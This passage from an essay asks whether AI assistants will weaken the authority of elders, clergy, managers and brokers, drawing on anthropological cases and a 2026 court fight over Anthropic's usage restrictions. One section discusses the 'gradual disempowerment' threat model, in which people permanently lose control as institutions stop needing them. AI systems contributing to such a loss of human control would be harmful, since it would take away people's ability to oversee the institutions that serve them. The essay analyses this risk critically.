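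### Elders, parents and clergy

Parents and clergy get some of their authority from answering questions, and AI assistants could weaken that part. An assistant will answer a question about rent or scripture at any hour, and it won't gossip. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people have easy access to limitless patience from other humans, and that AI can readily supply it. But parents' authority also comes from affection, money and a shared home, and an assistant can't leave anyone a house. Clergy also marry and bury people, and few mourners would want an assistant to conduct a funeral.

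In an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and others, AI reduces the reward for effort, so everyone learns less and shared knowledge decays. Robbins replies in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that a grandmother isn't working for that reward, so the change doesn't affect her. This is a good argument that grandmothers will keep teaching, but their grandchildren may stop asking them. Yir Yoront elders were still willing to lend their stone axes after steel ones arrived, but others had less need to borrow them.

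Elders' authority is probably most at risk where their grandchildren talk to an assistant in another language. *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2025) argues that AI content in dominant languages crowds out local languages, and that losing a language undermines elders' place in a community.

Advice can also lose its value when the way of life it concerned disappears. The Point's *on preservation* compares AI with what happened to the Crow of the northern Plains when the buffalo disappeared. "After this nothing happened," their chief Plenty Coups said. The philosopher Jonathan Lear took him to mean that Crow ideas of an honourable life no longer made sense. A father whose best advice is about work that AI now does might lose part of his role in the same way, however much his son loves him. But the Crow had also lost land and freedom, so their experience reflects conquest as much as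 the loss of a livelihood.

Parents and clergy will probably give less practical advice but keep most of their say over family duties and ritual. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same families for years and record whom people consulted before a marriage, a move or an operation, and whose objection changed the plan. A mother has lost authority if her daughter cites an assistant's advice against her and the family treats the matter as settled, but she still has it if the daughter asks the assistant how to persuade her.

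### Middle managers

Employers give managers the right to assign and judge work. Managers also carry orders down and reports up, and assistants can do much of that. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which workers were seventeen times likelier to put an obvious question to an AI agent than to their manager. The ratio doesn't show how many workers chose the agent, since it would be the same if 85 per cent chose the agent and 5 per cent the manager, or 17 per cent and 1 per cent. Obvious questions are also the most embarrassing to ask a boss, but a manager who never hears them may not notice who is struggling.

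Some people expect AI to make the middle layers of organisations unnecessary. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who predicted that executives would say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents would ask "how high?"

Farrell and Shalizi think this misunderstands what organisations do. They draw on Herbert Simon, who studied how administrators make decisions. A twentieth-century US work programme had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could show how much of one was worth giving up for the other. People at every level of an organisation make such choices. A very capable assistant could suggest a good compromise, but somebody would still need the right to impose it.

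AI may not help senior people control their juniors, either. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If those superiors started to rely on AI summaries, the officials could have their staff write documents that would produce flattering summaries. Farrell and Shalizi don't predict which side would gain.

Companies will probably employ fewer managers whose main job is to pass on information, and give more power to the people who set up the assistants and approve their work. The managers who remain won't necessarily have less authority, since three may decide more than ten used to. We can judge their authority better by what happens when an assistant gives an employee a task that seems unfair than by counting them. If the employee appeals to the manager and the manager can change the decision, the manager still has authority. A manager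 who can only explain the decision is more like the foremen at Edward River, who repeated the overseer's instructions.

### Brokers and agents

Estate agents, recruiters and insurance brokers earn money by knowing who wants to buy and who wants to sell. Assistants can search and compare offers, and increasingly negotiate and book, but they don't normally lend clients money or guarantee deals. On the evidence from Kerala, brokers who only make introductions are probably more vulnerable than mentors, professionals, parents or managers. Brokers who also provide credit will probably last longer.

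To judge whether estate agents have lost authority, researchers should look at how many people sell without one, and whether those who still use one accept the agent's advice about price. Falling commissions would be a poor sign, because an agent who charges 1 per cent on 100 houses earns as much as one who charges 2 per cent on 50 similar houses, and may have more influence.

The assistant could become a gatekeeper itself. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe an old tension between the people who produce information and those who distribute it, and think centralised ownership of AI models makes it worse. For example, a hotel might have to win over the company whose assistant books the rooms, as it once did with travel agents.

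### Are AI companies like the mission?

The missionaries at Mitchell River gave steel axes to people they thought deserving. AI companies also supply something their users can't make, and they have their own ideas about how it should be used. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes some of Anthropic's. For example, the company has blocked Claude from helping make biological weapons, and trains it to follow a written constitution that includes respect for privacy. Users may agree with these principles, but few had any part in choosing them.

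An AI company can alter an assistant overnight or withdraw it, whereas the missionaries couldn't change an axe after giving it away. But the company has less control than the missionaries in another way, because its users can switch to a rival. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run such a model, and its developer can't change that copy remotely.

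The mission also gained power because it came to run the store, the work and the housing. A company whose assistant only answers questions has far less control than that, but it would come much closer if the assistant also managed people's jobs, money and medical care.

The US government already treats this kind of dependence as dangerous. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and early in 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold one such designation, made under a law that covers the risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use.

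*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority thus accepted a developer's ability to influence its model as a security risk, based on what the developer might do.

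The law remains unsettled. In August a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation, in an order that called the government's record "slim" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, N.D. Cal. 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

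The ruling is good evidence that a powerful customer fears depending on an AI company. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users, who can't exclude a company from a country's defence contracts and may not know when an assistant has changed. These users also wouldn't necessarily become more independent if governments won the power to set the terms. When the state took over from the church at Edward River, residents still had an outsider in charge.

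### If institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century. If AI did most of that work, institutions would have much less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

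Competition could cause this without any AI system planning it. Companies that replaced people with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies could shift the problem elsewhere. For instance, a government that supported everyone who had lost their wages would gain economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control this way, and possibly go extinct.

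One present-day example of a government that depends less on its citizens is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it needs less tax from its citizens, it can pay less attention to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built when a state needed its citizens can survive when it needs them somewhat less, though Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

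Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues instead group large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A price, for instance, summarises a great deal about a product that the buyer never sees. Every summary leaves something out, and some people may gain from what is missing. In Farrell and Shalizi's example, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with bad until it just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how.

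On this view, AI will redistribute power among people, who will fight over it and build institutions to limit the damage. Libel law limited the damage from print, and deposit insurance limited the damage from banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that such protections took long, deliberate effort.

Part of their argument is out of date. In March 2025 they wrote that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. Assistants now carry out long tasks without ongoing direction. The comparison with bureaucracies still holds, because bureaucracies also carry out tasks. But the comparison is weaker on the main point in dispute, because every earlier bureaucracy needed people to staff it.

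Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for technological determinism. He says the paper includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. People resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as film and television writers did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also have different laws and welfare systems, so they are unlikely to all follow the same path.

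Kulveit and colleagues reply persuasively that resistance works best when someone needs the people who are resisting. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people can build protections before institutions stop needing people. The older cases support the idea that people lose influence when others no longer need what they supply. But none involved a society that stopped needing most of its members, so they can't show that the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

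Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone, and this intermediate stage may give some warning. If those teams win contracts even when their human members can't overrule the assistant, that would be early evidence for gradual disempowerment. If customers and regulators insist on a person who can overrule it, that would favour the view of Farrell and his colleagues.

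### How good is the comparison with older tools?

Most of the older cases come from small communities, whereas a city has thousands of doctors, employers and churches. Someone in a city who loses faith in one adviser can find another, which is a good reason to expect slower and patchier change there than at the Mitchell River mission. But people in cities spend much of their lives in small groups, such as families and offices, and a new tool can unsettle relations within these, as CT scanners did in two hospital departments. Having many advisers also protects a large society less if they all consult the same few assistants.

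A more serious difference is that assistants answer questions and take actions. A steel axe could make an elder less necessary, but it couldn't give advice in his place. Some users already ask Claude for permission. Assistants may therefore affect advisers more than the older tools did, and we can't use the older cases to predict how often people will accept a machine as an adviser.

Assistants also change after people adopt them, and faster than GPS receivers, whose changes took years. An AI company can correct a harmful habit in its assistant for all users within days, so some mistakes may be easier to reverse than Collingridge feared. It can also make the assistant's advice worse just as quickly, and users may not notice. A study of an assistant's effects may describe a version that people no longer use, so researchers will have to keep asking the same questions.

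Finally, managers may gain from assistants, since new tools didn't weaken every established leader in the older cases. The headman at Choulik and the Siane big-men gained because new goods reached others through them. Similarly, an assistant that managers configure and monitor should strengthen managers more than one that employees choose for themselves. A large company could test this by trying the two arrangements in different offices and comparing how often staff accept a manager's decision when the assistant recommends something else.
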